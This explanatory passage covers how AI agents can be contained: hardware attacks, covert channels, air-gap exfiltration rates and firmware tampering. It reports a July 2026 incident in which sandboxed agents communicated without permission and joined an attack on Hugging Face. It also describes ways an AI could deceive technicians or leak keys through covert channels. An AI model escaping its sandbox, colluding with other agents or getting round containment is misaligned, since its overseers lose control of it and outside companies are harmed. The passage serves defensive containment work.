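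The attacks on voltage and memory wiring require physical access to the hardware. An AI might persuade, pay or deceive a technician into helping, and Babcock and colleagues warned that a harmful action, such as plugging something in, can look innocent to someone who doesn't understand its technical significance. They thought it helped that only a few people need to deal with a contained AI, because the company can screen and train them. A company could also give an AI physical access by letting it run automated chip-testing equipment. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which a technician lacks but an AI that had taken over the server could provide.

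### What isolation removes

Suppose an AI company runs an agent's sandbox on a rented server that also hosts other customers' virtual machines. If the cloud provider moves those customers to other servers, the agent can no longer reach their secrets, including any keys it might otherwise have stolen with an attack like *Rain*.

An empty server also has no neighbouring program to receive messages. Lampson described how a program can signal to another on the same computer by changing how heavily it uses the machine. He called this kind of unintended communication path a covert channel. Any effect on the machine, however small, can carry information, although the channel may be very slow. Lampson thought limiting a covert channel's capacity would take fewer resources than closing it completely.

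A server with no other customers may still run the AI company's own work. Dedicated hardware, here a machine that holds only the one sandbox, puts that work out of reach too. If the model's weights and their decryption key are on other machines, a leak in the sandbox's processor can't expose them. The host's software still needs some secrets, such as passwords for managing the server, and the company has to make sure they don't give access to anything else.

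Dedicated hardware doesn't stop an AI from altering the machine. If the AI took over the host and changed its firmware, erasing the disks would not undo the change, and the next project to use the server would run on the altered firmware. The company would have to reinstall and check the firmware, or scrap the machine.

Removing the network connection creates an air gap. The AI then can't send its weights to another computer, and a stolen password is much less useful because the AI can't reach anything to log in to. A large model needs many servers, so the gap would normally surround a whole cluster of connected machines. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an air gap doesn't protect the tests researchers run inside it, the systems that monitor the AI, or the hardware. People also have to bring programs in and take results out.

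An air gap does not reduce the flow of data exactly to zero. Researchers, many of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, have repeatedly sent signals from disconnected computers to receivers nearby. Their published rates typically range from a few bits to a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, the times would be

32-byte key: 256 bits ÷ 1,000 = about a quarter of a second

1 terabyte of weights: 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 = about 250 years

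So an AI with a terabyte of weights could not copy itself out this way in any useful time, but it could send a key or a short message. It would need a receiver within range and someone to act on what arrived. The demonstrations generally assume an attacker who has already put software on the disconnected computer and placed a receiver nearby. A contained AI could supply the software but not the receiver, and a company can keep phones and other electronic devices out of the room.

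### The agents that got out in July 2026

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated an escape from OpenAI's sandboxes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

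OpenAI's technical report lists the causes as software flaws, login details left exposed on the internet, and indirect routes through the company's network. It doesn't include a hardware flaw among them. METR and Redwood did not examine the safeguards or the full extent of the break-in, so this account of the causes comes from OpenAI.

The incident is weak evidence that processors would have withstood an attack, because the agents found enough software flaws that they did not need to attack a chip. If companies close the easier routes, hardware flaws will matter more.

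The incident also fits Lampson's rule that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared software installation service that could reach the internet. OpenAI concluded that the lack of direct access "proved insufficient". It had provided the service because agents need software packages to do useful work, which is an example of the conflict between security and usefulness that Babcock and colleagues described.

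OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network restrictions around the sandbox and the wider cluster. It also bars those sandboxes from reaching the internet through another service, except for limited access to stored copies of web content when a task needs it. This isolation is stronger than before, but it is not an air gap, and it relies on hypervisors and processors to contain the code. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar sandbox escapes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

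### Keeping a model inside the company

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the July attack. Customers had no access to the model, but withholding it from release did not stop it from reaching Hugging Face.

By November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep all their future leading models internal, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

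Mills doesn't name the sources or describe the tests, so it's unclear from the report whether the containment failed because of weak sandboxes, very capable models or both. An Anthropic spokesperson publicly agreed with the critics that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

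A company that keeps a model internal can set a much lower limit on outgoing data and keep outsiders from misusing the model. But if the company wants the model to help with research, it has to give the model code to work on and computers to run experiments, and staff will act on the results. An air-gapped test machine would have none of these connections.
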